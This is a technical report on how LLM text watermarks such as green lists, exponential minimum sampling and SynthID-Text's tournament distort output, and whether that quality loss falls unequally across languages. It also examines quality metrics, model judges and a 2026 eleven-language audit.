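Tsur and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, as they answered financial questions and completed code. About 90% of the time, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.5, which they call the low-entropy regime. This suggests that at most steps a watermark has less freedom than it would in a choice among 16 equally likely words.

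However, the 90% figure includes steps where the top token has a probability of only 0.5, far below 0.99. If all the other tokens at such a step have the opposite colour, the shift is the full 0.328 nats, so the figure doesn't show that the watermark leaves nine out of ten tokens unaffected. The study also did not compare languages. A tokenizer that splits words finely would probably produce more near-certain tokens, but a model with little training in a language might be unsure even about word endings.

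Computer code is a useful comparison, since much of it is predictable and a single wrong token can stop it from working. *CATMark* (2025) warns that changing a confident prediction can harm both the quality and the function of the output. Gu and colleagues tested a green-list watermark with δ = 2 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first-attempt solve rate fell from 31.8% to 26.2%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 34.1% to 27.4%. The watermark was also harder to detect in code than in ordinary prose. A watermark can therefore noticeably damage predictable text while leaving only a weak signal, as the count of wrong pieces would suggest. Prose tolerates errors better than code, since a reader can usually understand a misspelled word.

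### Choosing tokens with secret random numbers

Some watermarks avoid raising the probability of wrong tokens on average by replacing the random numbers used in sampling with numbers that look random but come from a secret key. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls proposing such a scheme while on leave at OpenAI. It requires a temperature above zero, because at zero there is no randomness to replace.

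*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) gives the rule, known as exponential minimum sampling. The key and some information about the position in the text, such as the preceding tokens, generate a number ξ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The system then chooses the token with the smallest value of

−ln(ξ) / p,

where p is the token's probability. Suppose the numbers for the neighbour example are 0.40 for "kind", 0.85 for "quiet", 0.30 for "loud" and 0.60 for "stupid". Their negative logarithms are 0.92, 0.16, 1.20 and 0.51. Dividing these by the probabilities of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7% gives 1.7, 0.8, 6.0 and 7.3, so the system writes "quiet". A high ξ helps a token to win, and a detector with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the chosen tokens have unusually high ones.

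The rule preserves the token probabilities because, if ξ is uniformly random, −ln(ξ)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several such events, the probability that a given one happens first is proportional to its rate. The rates here are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so the rule chooses "kind" 53% of the time over many random keys, as in ordinary sampling. Other papers describe the same scheme as adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logits and choosing the token with the highest total.

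The green-list watermark lacks this property. With δ = 2, the 99% piece in the earlier sentence has an average probability of only 96.5% over all the ways to colour the vocabulary. With exponential sampling, the average remains 99% and the expected number of wrong pieces stays at 0.30.

### The SynthID-Text tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses tokens by tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the procedure for each new token:

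1. The system computes a seed from the last four tokens and a secret key.
2. For each round of the tournament, the seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
3. The system draws candidates from the model's probabilities, after any adjustment for temperature or top-p. Three rounds need eight candidates, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. The candidates compete in random pairs. The higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

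A detector recomputes the scores for a finished text and checks whether their average is above one half. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates for each token, so practical software calculates the effect on the probabilities directly. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, give the formula for one round:

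new p = p × (1 + s − μ),

where s is the token's score and μ is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1.

If "quiet" and "stupid" score 1, μ is 27%. "Kind" falls from 53% to 39% and "loud" from 20% to 14%, while "quiet" rises to 34% and "stupid" to 13%. With the opposite scores, "kind" would rise to 68%. The average of 39% and 68% is the original 53%, apart from rounding. The same is true of every token, because swapping the scores turns the multiplier 1 + s − μ into 1 − s + μ, and the average of the two is 1. A random key is equally likely to produce either set of scores, so one round leaves each token's average probability across keys unchanged, and so does any number of rounds.

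The proof requires exactly two competitors in each match. SynthID-Text also has a setting with more competitors, which makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the probabilities even on average.

### What "distortion-free" does not guarantee

The basic guarantee covers a single token, averaged over random keys. Park and colleagues state that their version of the theorem does not apply to a fixed key or to a whole sequence. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) proposes the more precise name "marginally distortion-free" and argues that the usual name hides a drawback that every watermark has.

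The difference matters because a provider cannot use a new key for every text. The detector would have to try every key, and each attempt is another chance of a false alarm. According to a formula in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test with a 1% false-alarm rate per key would wrongly flag 63% of human texts if the detector tried 100 keys and accepted any match.

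*MirrorMark* (2026) notes that exponential sampling always picks the same token for the same prompt and key, while tournament sampling keeps some randomness. Suppose the final piece of a word has a 1% chance of being wrong. Whenever the same seed and probabilities come up, exponential sampling will always get that piece wrong with about one key in a hundred and always get it right with the rest. The error rate averaged over keys is still 1%, but a user with an unlucky key would see a consistent misspelling.

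Wu and colleagues calculated how much probability has to move between tokens once the watermark key is fixed. For exponential sampling, which is distortion-free, the average is 1 − Σp², where p is each token's probability. That is 94% when 16 words are equally likely, but only 2% when one token has 99% probability and there is one alternative. The green-list watermark with δ = 2 moves 38% when the green list holds half the probability. By this measure, a distortion-free watermark can change an open choice much more than the green list does.

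They also generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For machine translation, the average gap in BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, was 0.8 points between two runs without a watermark, 3.8 with the green list at δ = 2, and 5.6 with exponential sampling. The experiment mainly shows a loss of variety. The larger gap for exponential sampling doesn't mean its translations were worse, because the researchers took the absolute difference for each prompt, so a repeated response that was better than average counted as bias just as much as a worse one. When they generated one response per prompt, the distortion-free schemes caused no significant loss of quality.

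Within a single text, a similar problem arises when the same few tokens recur. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "tea" or "coffee" in two places, and the preceding tokens produce the same seed both times. Ordinary sampling would write "tea" twice in a quarter of texts. With exponential sampling, half of the keys produce "tea" twice and the other half produce "coffee" twice. Averaged across keys, each word still has a 50% probability in each place, so the single-token guarantee holds, but the texts are more repetitive than under ordinary sampling. Dathathri and colleagues warn that repeated contexts can trap a model in a loop.

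Their remedy is repeated context masking. The system records which groups of four tokens it has already used as seeds in a response and samples normally when one recurs. This extends the guarantee to a whole response, again averaged over keys. Extending it to several responses requires keeping the record across them and makes the watermark harder to detect. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes a detector that also skips repeated contexts, so it counts only tokens that could carry the watermark.

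In ordinary use, one key can behave much like many keys, because different contexts produce different seeds. This may help explain why Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses in a live test of about 20 million Gemini responses. But a rating pooled over all users could hide a loss of quality in a language that few of them use.

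### Predictions for languages with high fertility

The calculations lead to several predictions for languages that need many tokens per sentence. Testing these predictions requires running one multilingual model with the same temperature, truncation and watermark strength in each language.

In a language with higher fertility (more tokens per word) than English, a green-list watermark should cause a smaller average shift per token if the model predicts most of the extra tokens with near-certainty. The total shift per sentence should then rise much less than the number of tokens. A researcher with access to the logits can calculate both exactly. The watermark should be harder to detect from 200 tokens of the higher-fertility language than from 200 tokens of English, though the gap should shrink when the texts have the same content instead of the same length.

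A watermark should increase malformed words more in other languages than in English, and most in languages where the model's predictions of how words continue are less certain. Truncating with top-p before adding the watermark should remove much of this increase. If it does not, the extra errors probably have another cause, such as poor choices between whole words.

Distortion-free watermarks should not increase the average number of malformed words in any language when a study uses many keys and masks repeated contexts. With only one or two keys, some words may repeatedly come out wrong by chance, and researchers comparing languages could mistake this for a general effect.

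Repeated contexts may nevertheless put some languages at a disadvantage. Four tokens often cover several English words, but they cover only one word in a language that needs four tokens per word, so the same four tokens will recur whenever a common word does. Without masking, a distortion-free watermark should therefore produce more repetitive wording in such languages. Masking should preserve quality, but fewer tokens would carry the watermark, making it harder to detect. Counting repeated groups of four tokens in translations of the same text would show how large this effect could be without generating any watermarked text.

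## Measuring a quality loss in more than one language

The last premise of the argument that some languages lose more quality than others is that shifted probabilities make the text worse for readers. Testing this requires a quality measure whose scores mean the same thing in Hindi as in English, and none of the usual measures fully meets that requirement. Some also miss more damage in languages with little training text, which could make unequal losses look equal.

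### Scores that compare texts automatically

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprisal per token, in nats, under a separate reference model. Nemecek and colleagues turn it into a preservation score:

preservation = exp(−|log PPL with watermark − log PPL without|).

If a watermark raises perplexity from 20 to 25, the score is 20/25, or 0.8. A fall from 25 to 20 also gives 0.8, so the score counts an improvement as a loss. Perplexity also doesn't detect factual errors, and text that repeats itself can have low perplexity because repetition is easy to predict.

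The score depends on how well the reference model predicts text in each language. When Nemecek and colleagues switched from one reference model to another, the Hindi score for one combination of model and watermark rose from 0.27 to 0.51. The score also depends on the reference model's tokenizer. Suppose a watermark adds 20 nats of surprisal to a paragraph in each of two languages. If the reference model splits the first paragraph into 100 tokens and the second into 200, average surprisal per token rises by 0.2 nats in the first and 0.1 in the second, giving scores of 0.82 and 0.90. The second language therefore appears to lose less quality, although the watermark added the same total surprisal to both paragraphs.

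MAUVE compares two sets of texts. It converts each text into a vector with a language model, groups similar vectors and measures how differently the two sets fall into the groups. A score of 1 means the sets are indistinguishable, and 0 means they are completely separate. Because MAUVE ignores which text answers which prompt, swapping the answers to two questions would leave the score unchanged. It could also favour a language that the vector model represents poorly, since good and bad texts in that language may get similar vectors.

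BERTScore compares texts in pairs, here the outputs with and without the watermark for one prompt. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. Unrelated texts already get a fairly high raw score, and how high depends on the language. Researchers therefore rescale it:

rescaled score = (raw score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the average for unrelated texts in that language. If the baseline is 0.80 for English and 0.88 for Hindi, a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0.70 in English and 0.50 in Hindi.

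BERTScore works best when there is roughly one right thing to say, as in translation. When Nemecek and colleagues had models continue a sentence freely, the average rescaled score was below zero for every watermark, so two continuations of the same prompt were less alike than unrelated sentences, though both could still be good. Generating a second set of texts without the watermark would show how much two ordinary outputs differ, and only a larger difference would be evidence of an effect. All three scores measure distance from the model's usual output, and in the audit they often ranked the languages differently.

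### Test scores and baseline gaps

A test with known answers avoids this problem. Researchers can ask the same questions in every language, switch the intervention on and count how many previously correct answers become wrong. But a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which a model may still get right even if its prose has got worse.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, retrained models on English examples to produce less toxic text, rather than intervening during decoding. For one model, BLOOM-7.1B, perplexity averaged over 17 languages rose from 19.1 to 21.6, while scores on three multiple-choice tests in four languages hardly changed. They reported median perplexities because a few degenerate outputs had extreme values. A median is more stable than a mean, but it would barely change if one Hindi text in ten became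 nonsense.

One of the three tests, a multilingual MMLU, could barely have shown a loss. BLOOM scored between 27% and 29% on it before and after the training, and guessing among four options gives 25%. This floor effect is most likely in a model's weakest languages. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, gives better evidence that little quality was lost. Its scores were about 47% in Vietnamese and 50% in Chinese, and neither changed by more than 0.6 points.

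A low baseline can also make a loss look larger. If accuracy falls from 90% to 87% in English and from 35% to 32% in Yoruba, both languages lose 3 points. But English loses 5% of its score above the 25% expected from guessing, while Yoruba loses 30%. The actual loss can also be larger, because a green-list watermark causes more new errors when a model is less sure how words continue.

Baseline quality still differs widely between languages in 2026. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had 53 models translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back. How well the meaning was preserved correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. That share is 6% for German and 0.0001% for Fijian. The gap between languages has narrowed with successive model releases.

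High scores can also hide losses. Burkert and colleagues replaced 22 of their original sentences because strong models translated them almost perfectly, so the sentences couldn't distinguish one model from another. Slight damage from an intervention might not show up on such sentences either. A test of moderate difficulty in English may therefore be too hard in Fijian and too easy in German, and miss a loss in both.

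### Language models as judges

Many studies ask another language model to score a text or choose the better of two. This is inexpensive and needs no reference answer. Most checks of such judges have used English, where the judges do best. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. It reports that 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, and eight made no direct check. One paper that built a judge for dialogue in five languages compared it with human raters only in English.

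Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges correct answers in 25 languages and asked whether each answer was correct, so a perfect judge would always say yes. They measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The abstract gives an average of about 0.3, but the values in the main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

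Those values make the judges look worse than they were. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers in one question-answering task, yet its kappa was only 0.14. Because nearly every verdict was "correct", two verdicts would match 95.4% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of 96.1%. A low kappa is more worrying where accuracy was also low, as with GPT-4o, which accepted only 66% of the correct summaries.

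In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) translated 419 pairs of answers into Chinese. In each pair, one answer follows the instructions better than the other. The table shows how often four judges chose the better answer, with half credit for a tie.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
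| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |

Language does not explain all of the changed verdicts. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts in English, almost as many as translation did. A language model also translated the answers, which may have made some of them better or worse. The drop in accuracy is more informative, and it is modest for a language with as much training text as Chinese.

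The drop may be much larger elsewhere. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on choosing between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in 15 languages. Accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than chance. Part of this gap reflects knowledge of the subject, since the task requires that as well as the ability to read the language.

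An unreliable judge tends to make a quality loss look smaller than it is. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) deliberately damaged good texts, for example by cutting sentences or changing numbers, and checked whether a small judge model chose the original. Excluding ties, it did so 83.5% of the time in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili. Suppose a watermark does equal damage in both languages, so that the unwatermarked text is really better in 80% of pairs. If the judge errs at random and is as accurate as in KC's test, it will choose the unwatermarked text in 70% of Hindi pairs (0.8 × 0.835 + 0.2 × 0.165) and 60% of Swahili pairs. An even split would mean no loss, so the damage would look only half as large in Swahili as in Hindi.

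KC's accuracy figures are rough because they come from one judge and ten original texts per language. The types of damage also may not be equivalent across languages, since one of them removes capitalised words and the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters. Still, the method is a good way to check a judge before using it, provided native speakers confirm the damage is similar in each language.

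Judges may be especially bad at noticing the broken words that a green-list watermark is likely to cause. Burkert and colleagues also asked models whether sentences in 30 languages contained errors. The best model's verdicts correlated only 0.36 with the correct answers, and models accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones. Linguists wrote these sentences to be difficult and kept the hardest, so models would do better on ordinary mistakes. But a judge that misses a wrong Finnish suffix would also miss one introduced by a watermark.

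Translating every text into English before judging it would not solve this, because a translator will often correct a misspelled word, and the English version would then look fine even if the original annoyed its readers. Comparing texts in English does work for judging whether meaning is preserved. In the round-trip test of Burkert and colleagues, the judges only had to compare English with English, and their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional annotators.

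### Ratings by native speakers

Native speakers notice things that model judges miss. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares the two on text in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence, and 0.16 for whether the text was correct Bashkir, and the last was not statistically significant. On this last criterion, the judges ranked an old GPT-2 model above a much larger recent one, while the native speakers ranked them the other way round.

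The judges also used less of the scale than native speakers did. Average scores for different models ranged from 1.16 to 3.82 among native speakers but only from 1.89 to 2.89 among judges. A one-point drop for a Bashkir reader might therefore be only about 0.4 points in a judge's scores. If judges use the full scale for English, the same loss in quality would look smaller in Bashkir than in English.

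Human ratings are also hard to compare across languages, because each language usually has different raters. Hindi raters may be stricter than English ones, for example. Comparing scores with and without the intervention removes this difference if the stricter raters deduct the same amount from every text, but it doesn't help if one group avoids the ends of the scale. Asking raters which of two texts is better, without revealing which has the watermark, avoids the scale, though raters can still differ in how small a flaw they notice.

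### Equal token limits

Researchers often cap output length in tokens. Nemecek and colleagues used a limit of 200, and the average text came close to it in the experiments where models continued a sentence. A 200-token limit allows almost seven sentences in a language that needs 30 tokens per sentence, but just over three in a language that needs 60.

Burkert and colleagues found that Khmer takes 2.2 times as many tokens per character as English with Google's tokenizer, and more than ten times as many with Mistral's and NVIDIA's. If 200 tokens hold about 900 characters of English, they would hold about 400 characters of Khmer with Google's tokenizer and fewer than 90 with the other two, which may not be enough for a full sentence.

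Unequal text lengths can bias a comparison in either direction. A shorter text gives the model less room to contradict itself or wander off the subject, so the watermark may seem to do less damage. But a shorter text is also more likely to stop mid-thought, and a judge may mark it down for that with or without the watermark, making any further loss harder to detect. It would be fairer to let models finish their answers, with a generous length limit as a safeguard. Researchers could then report damage per sentence as well as per token.

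### Measuring inequality between languages

The simplest summary across languages is the worst language's score. It is easy to understand but sensitive to chance. If eleven languages truly lose the same amount of quality and each measurement has a standard error of one point, the worst language will on average appear 1.6 points below the mean. Nemecek and colleagues check their worst detection results by averaging the bottom two languages.

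The four-fifths rule, from US hiring guidelines, flags every group whose score is below 80% of the best group's. If the best-preserved language scores 0.95, the rule flags any language below 0.76.

Generalized entropy uses all the scores. In spite of its name, it has nothing to do with a model's uncertainty about the next token. For L languages with scores y₁ to y_L and mean ȳ, the version in the watermark audit is

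GE₂ = (1/2L) Σ [(y_i/ȳ)² − 1],

which is half the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is zero when all the scores are equal. Unlike the gap between the best and worst language, it splits exactly into inequality between language families and inequality within them.

Suppose English scores 0.96, Dutch 0.92, Hindi 0.82 and Bengali 0.78. The mean is 0.87 and GE₂ is 0.0035. Replacing each score with its family's average, 0.94 for the two Germanic languages and 0.80 for the two Indic ones, leaves 92% of the inequality. The other 8% comes from differences between languages in the same family.

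A high share of inequality between families can be an artefact of the sample. A family with only one language has no inequality within it, so all of that language's difference from the others counts as a difference between families. Six of the eight families in the audit have a single language. If the eleven languages were assigned at random to families of the same sizes, the share between families would still average 70%, so a share of 75% would be very weak evidence that family matters. Nemecek and colleagues therefore compare each result with all 4,620 possible assignments.

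The results of the four-fifths rule and generalized entropy both depend on whether the scores measure quality preserved or quality lost. For example, if loss is the distance from 1, two languages with preservation scores of 0.95 and 0.90 have losses of 0.05 and 0.10.

| | Preservation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Language B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Lower value as a share of the higher | 95% | 50% |
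| GE₂ | 0.0004 | 0.056 |

Language B easily passes the four-fifths rule on preservation, although it loses twice as much quality as language A. The inequality is about 150 times as large when measured on losses instead of preservation. The gap between the languages is 0.05 in both columns, but the average it is divided by is much smaller for losses.

When preservation scores are near 1, taking their ratio makes almost any difference between languages look small, so passing the four-fifths rule is weak evidence of equal treatment. Ratios of losses exaggerate the difference when both losses are tiny. For example, a loss of 0.002 is twice a loss of 0.001, but no reader would notice either. The safest summary is the loss in each language with its margin of error, along with some indication of how a loss of that size affects a text.

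### What a sound test needs

A sound test would give one model the same prompts in every language, with and without the intervention, and keep the temperature, truncation and other settings fixed. Translated prompts keep the content the same but can sound unnatural. Nemecek and colleagues used translated sentences in one set of experiments and prompts written by native speakers in another, which is a reasonable way to check whether the choice matters. For watermarks, the test should also use several keys.

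The safety effect has to be equal too. Researchers could test several watermark strengths in each language and compare the quality losses at the strengths that give, say, 98% detection, with the same rate of false alarms and texts of similar content. If Hindi loses 2 points at a strength that gives only 75% detection, it might lose 5 points at 98%. For steering, researchers could compare losses at the same rate of harmful answers. The audit instead compared quality at fixed settings, which is what users experience when a provider uses one setting for every language. Both comparisons are therefore worth reporting.

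Native speakers should then compare the paired texts blind and count the malformed words. Researchers should also record language adherence (the share of answers in the language of the prompt), because an answer that switches to fluent English may get a good score from a judge but be useless to the person who asked. Model judges could then compare more texts if they first pass a test on damaged samples in each language.

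Such a test has to be large because it subtracts the quality loss in English from the loss in Hindi, and the difference contains the random error from both estimates. With 500 pairs per language, as in the audit, and no ties, the share of readers who prefer the unwatermarked text would have to differ by about 6 percentage points between the two languages to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 4,800 pairs per language.

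## What watermarking experiments found across languages

The most direct evidence on whether watermarks reduce quality more in some languages than in others comes from the August 2026 audit by Nemecek and colleagues. They tested six watermarks in eleven languages and found large differences. In several cases, a watermark changed the text only slightly in most languages but drastically in one. The reasons are much less clear, and the worst results came from two watermarks that should barely have affected quality.

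### How the audit worked

The languages were English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. All are in the top two levels of a common six-level classification of languages by available data, so the results may not carry over to languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

Nemecek and colleagues used three open models that are small by current standards: Mistral NeMo (12 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). They tested a base version of each, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. The base models continued sentences that were translations of one another, and the instruction-tuned models answered prompts written by native speakers.

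For every combination of language, watermark, model and version, the researchers generated 500 texts with the watermark and 500 without it from the same prompts. The temperature was 0.7, and every text had 100 to 200 tokens. The audit contains about 200,000 pairs.

Three of the watermarks use green lists. KGW, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, draws a new list at each token, while Unigram keeps one list for the whole text. XSIR gives words with the same meaning in different languages the same colour so that the watermark can survive translation. The other three, DIP, SynthID-Text and EXPEdit, are designed to be distortion-free. DIP changes the probabilities before the system samples from them, whereas SynthID-Text and EXPEdit use secret random numbers to control the sampling.

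### Results for base models

The table gives average MAUVE scores over the eleven languages, with the lowest-scoring language in brackets. A score of 1 means watermarked and unwatermarked texts are indistinguishable as groups.

| Watermark | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | 0.973 (Hindi 0.933) | 0.932 (Japanese 0.878) | 0.947 (Hindi 0.864) |
| KGW | 0.947 (Japanese 0.879) | 0.855 (Arabic 0.435) | 0.889 (Hindi 0.471) |
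| XSIR | 0.859 (Hindi 0.642) | 0.683 (French 0.461) | 0.850 (Hindi 0.603) |
| Unigram | 0.747 (Arabic 0.420) | 0.638 (Spanish 0.444) | 0.734 (Hindi 0.123) |
| SynthID-Text | 0.187 (Arabic 0.020) | 0.095 (Turkish 0.029) | 0.183 (Vietnamese 0.035) |
| EXPEdit | 0.079 (Arabic 0.006) | 0.013 (Japanese 0.006) | 0.067 (Arabic 0.013) |

KGW affected languages unequally on Qwen, where Hindi scored 0.471 and the other ten languages averaged 0.93. With Unigram on the same model, Hindi scored 0.123 and the others averaged 0.80. Without a watermark, 98.8% of Qwen's texts for Hindi prompts were in Hindi, and the six watermarks lowered that share by an average of only 3.9 percentage points, so Qwen did not simply switch to another language.

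The model matters as much as the watermark. KGW barely changed Mistral's output in any language but greatly changed Gemma's output in Arabic. DIP was the only watermark that kept every language at 80% or more of the best language's score on all three models.

That rule flagged ten of the eleven languages on every model for SynthID-Text and EXPEdit, which makes both watermarks look extremely unequal. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that these two distort text most on average and also most unevenly across languages. The claim about unevenness depends on dividing by very small averages. EXPEdit on Gemma has an inequality index of 0.574, but the standard deviation between languages is only about 0.014 points, because the watermark altered the text almost completely in all of them. Unigram, the green-list watermark, varied far more between languages when measured in points, with a standard deviation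 of about 0.22 on Qwen, even though its index there is only 0.043.

### Results for instruction-tuned models

Most of the differences nearly disappeared in the instruction-tuned versions. KGW, Unigram, XSIR and DIP all averaged at least 0.98 on every model, and their lowest score in any language was 0.927, for Unigram on Qwen in Hindi. Hindi still had lower perplexity-based scores, with Unigram on Qwen averaging 0.885 over all languages and 0.700 in Hindi.

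SynthID-Text's scores varied widely across languages on two models. On Mistral it averaged 0.721 but scored 0.066 in Arabic, and on Qwen it averaged 0.833 but scored 0.237 in Turkish. On Gemma it averaged 0.994, with no language below 0.979. EXPEdit's average ranged from 0.480 on Mistral, where it scored 0.023 in Arabic, to 0.840 on Gemma.

Part of the quality loss in Arabic and Turkish came from answers in the wrong language. The table shows the share of answers in the prompt's language, with the watermarked figure averaged over all six watermarks.

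| Model and language | Without a watermark | With a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, English | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| Mistral, Arabic | 67.6% | 52.0% |
| Qwen, English | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 81.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen, Turkish | 95.6% | 82.1% |

These may be the audit's most important numbers in practice, because someone who asks a question in Arabic will probably be more bothered by an answer in another language than by an unusual choice of words. Gemma didn't have this problem, and its average share changed by only 0.4 points. The figures combine six watermarks, so they don't show whether all of them caused the switching or only one or two. When Nemecek and colleagues kept only the answers in the right language, MAUVE scores for SynthID-Text and EXPEdit rose in the worst-affected languages, but both watermarks still ranked as the most distorting.

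The smaller quality losses also came with weaker watermarks. With one detection threshold for all languages and a 1% false-alarm rate, detectors caught an average of more than 93% of base-model texts marked with KGW, DIP, SynthID-Text or EXPEdit. For instruction-tuned models, the average was below 70% in 16 of the 18 combinations of watermark and model. SynthID-Text left Gemma's answers almost unchanged, but the detector caught only 60% of them.

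Nemecek and colleagues attribute the weaker detection to higher entropy in the instruction-tuned output. This is hard to reconcile with how watermarks work, since higher entropy normally lets a watermark influence more word choices. Dathathri and colleagues note that training on human feedback can reduce a model's entropy. Lower entropy would explain both the weaker detection and the smaller quality loss, but the audit did not record the models' entropy. It also changed both the prompts and the models, so the smaller quality loss may not be due to instruction tuning alone.

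Detection rates also differed between languages and were sometimes lower for English. With XSIR on the base version of Qwen, the detector caught 82% of watermarked Hindi texts and 17% of English ones.

### Which languages lost most

English never had the lowest quality score in the audit, which compared languages on three measures for each of 36 combinations of watermark, model and version. Of these 108 comparisons, Turkish scored lowest in 28, Arabic in 26, Hindi in 18 and Vietnamese in 10. Dutch, Japanese, French, Spanish and Chinese accounted for the other 26.

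Portuguese never came last either, and Chinese did so only three times, as often as Spanish. So the results don't clearly separate English from the other languages, or Latin scripts from non-Latin ones. In many cases, the language that came last also lost very little quality. French, for example, had the lowest MAUVE score for DIP on the instruction-tuned Qwen, at 0.985.

The quality gaps did not follow language families either. In the base models, differences between families accounted for an average of 69.3% of the inequality in MAUVE scores. Randomly reassigning the languages to families of the same sizes gave a median of 71.6%, and 57% of the reassignments accounted for at least as much inequality as the real families (p = .57). In the instruction-tuned models, the share was 90.8%, with a p-value of .039, or .078 after correction for multiple tests. Only five combinations, all using SynthID-Text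 or EXPEdit, had enough inequality to be included in the instruction-tuned test. Detection gaps, however, followed families more than chance would predict, with corrected p-values of .009 for base models and .033 for instruction-tuned ones.

The three quality measures often differed on which language had lost the most quality. For KGW on the base version of Mistral, Japanese scored lowest by MAUVE, Vietnamese by BERTScore and Spanish by perplexity. Across models, the rankings of languages by MAUVE and by perplexity had an average correlation of only 0.03 for KGW, with one correlation as low as −0.80. The measures agreed much more for SynthID-Text and EXPEdit, with average correlations of 0.68 to 0.81, perhaps because these methods changed the text enough for every measure to detect it.

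Which watermark ranks best depends on the measure. DIP had the highest MAUVE scores in the base models, but its perplexity scores, which averaged 0.77 to 0.81, were lower than those of all three green-list watermarks. Changing the reference model can also remove almost all of a measured loss. With XSIR on Qwen, the perplexity score for Hindi was 0.75 under one reference model and 0.98 under another.

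These results therefore show, at most, that some combinations of watermark and model changed text much more in one language than in others, and that English was never the language that changed most. The audit doesn't reliably rank languages from best to worst.

### Does the number of tokens explain the damage?

Nemecek and colleagues tried to predict the quality scores from four properties of each language and model: fertility (tokens per sentence), whether the language uses the Latin script, how often the model's unwatermarked output stayed in the language, and how poorly another model predicted that output. They fitted a separate straight line for each property, using 33 points, one for each language on each of the three models.

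Fertility was the best predictor for the watermarks that change probabilities before sampling. In the base models, it accounted for 39% of the variation in MAUVE scores for KGW, 25% for Unigram and 23% for DIP. The figure was 9% for XSIR, which was not statistically significant, and under 3% for SynthID-Text and EXPEdit.

With perplexity scores in the instruction-tuned models, the link was even stronger, at 45% for KGW and 56% for Unigram. With BERTScore, there was no significant link for any watermark. The researchers suggest that BERTScore's range is too narrow to register this kind of damage. That is plausible, but the finding still rests on two of their three measures.

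The 33 points are also not fully independent, because each of the eleven languages appears three times, once for each model. With only eleven independent points, an R² of 0.39 would still be significant, but 0.25 and 0.23 would not. The effective number of independent points is somewhere between 11 and 33, because the three models have different tokenizers. A few extreme results, such as Hindi on Qwen, might also account for much of the pattern. Repeating the analysis without Hindi would show whether they do.

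Nemecek and colleagues suggest that distortion accumulates in languages with more tokens per sentence because each sentence receives more interventions. The 200-token limit makes the simple form of this explanation doubtful. Texts from the base models averaged between 187 and 197 tokens, depending on the model, so a Hindi text received about as many interventions as an English one, spread over fewer sentences. Since MAUVE compares whole texts, extra interventions per sentence should not by themselves give Hindi a lower score.

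Fertility could still matter because it changes what kind of tokens a text contains. Suppose an English text consists of 200 one-token words, and a text in another language consists of 100 two-token words. Both receive 200 interventions. In the earlier example, the model gave the correct second piece of a word a probability of 99%, and KGW with a bias of 2 raised the average error rate from 1% to 3.5%. At those rates, the second text would have 3.5 malformed words on average instead of 1. The English text has no second pieces, so it would have none either way. At the audit's temperature of 0.7, the error rates would be lower, but the watermark would still multiply them. The audit did not count malformed words, so it can't confirm this mechanism.

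Fertility may also be a proxy for a model's proficiency in a language, since both depend on the training text. The audit cannot separate these causes because it fits one property at a time and its analysis includes no direct measure of training data.

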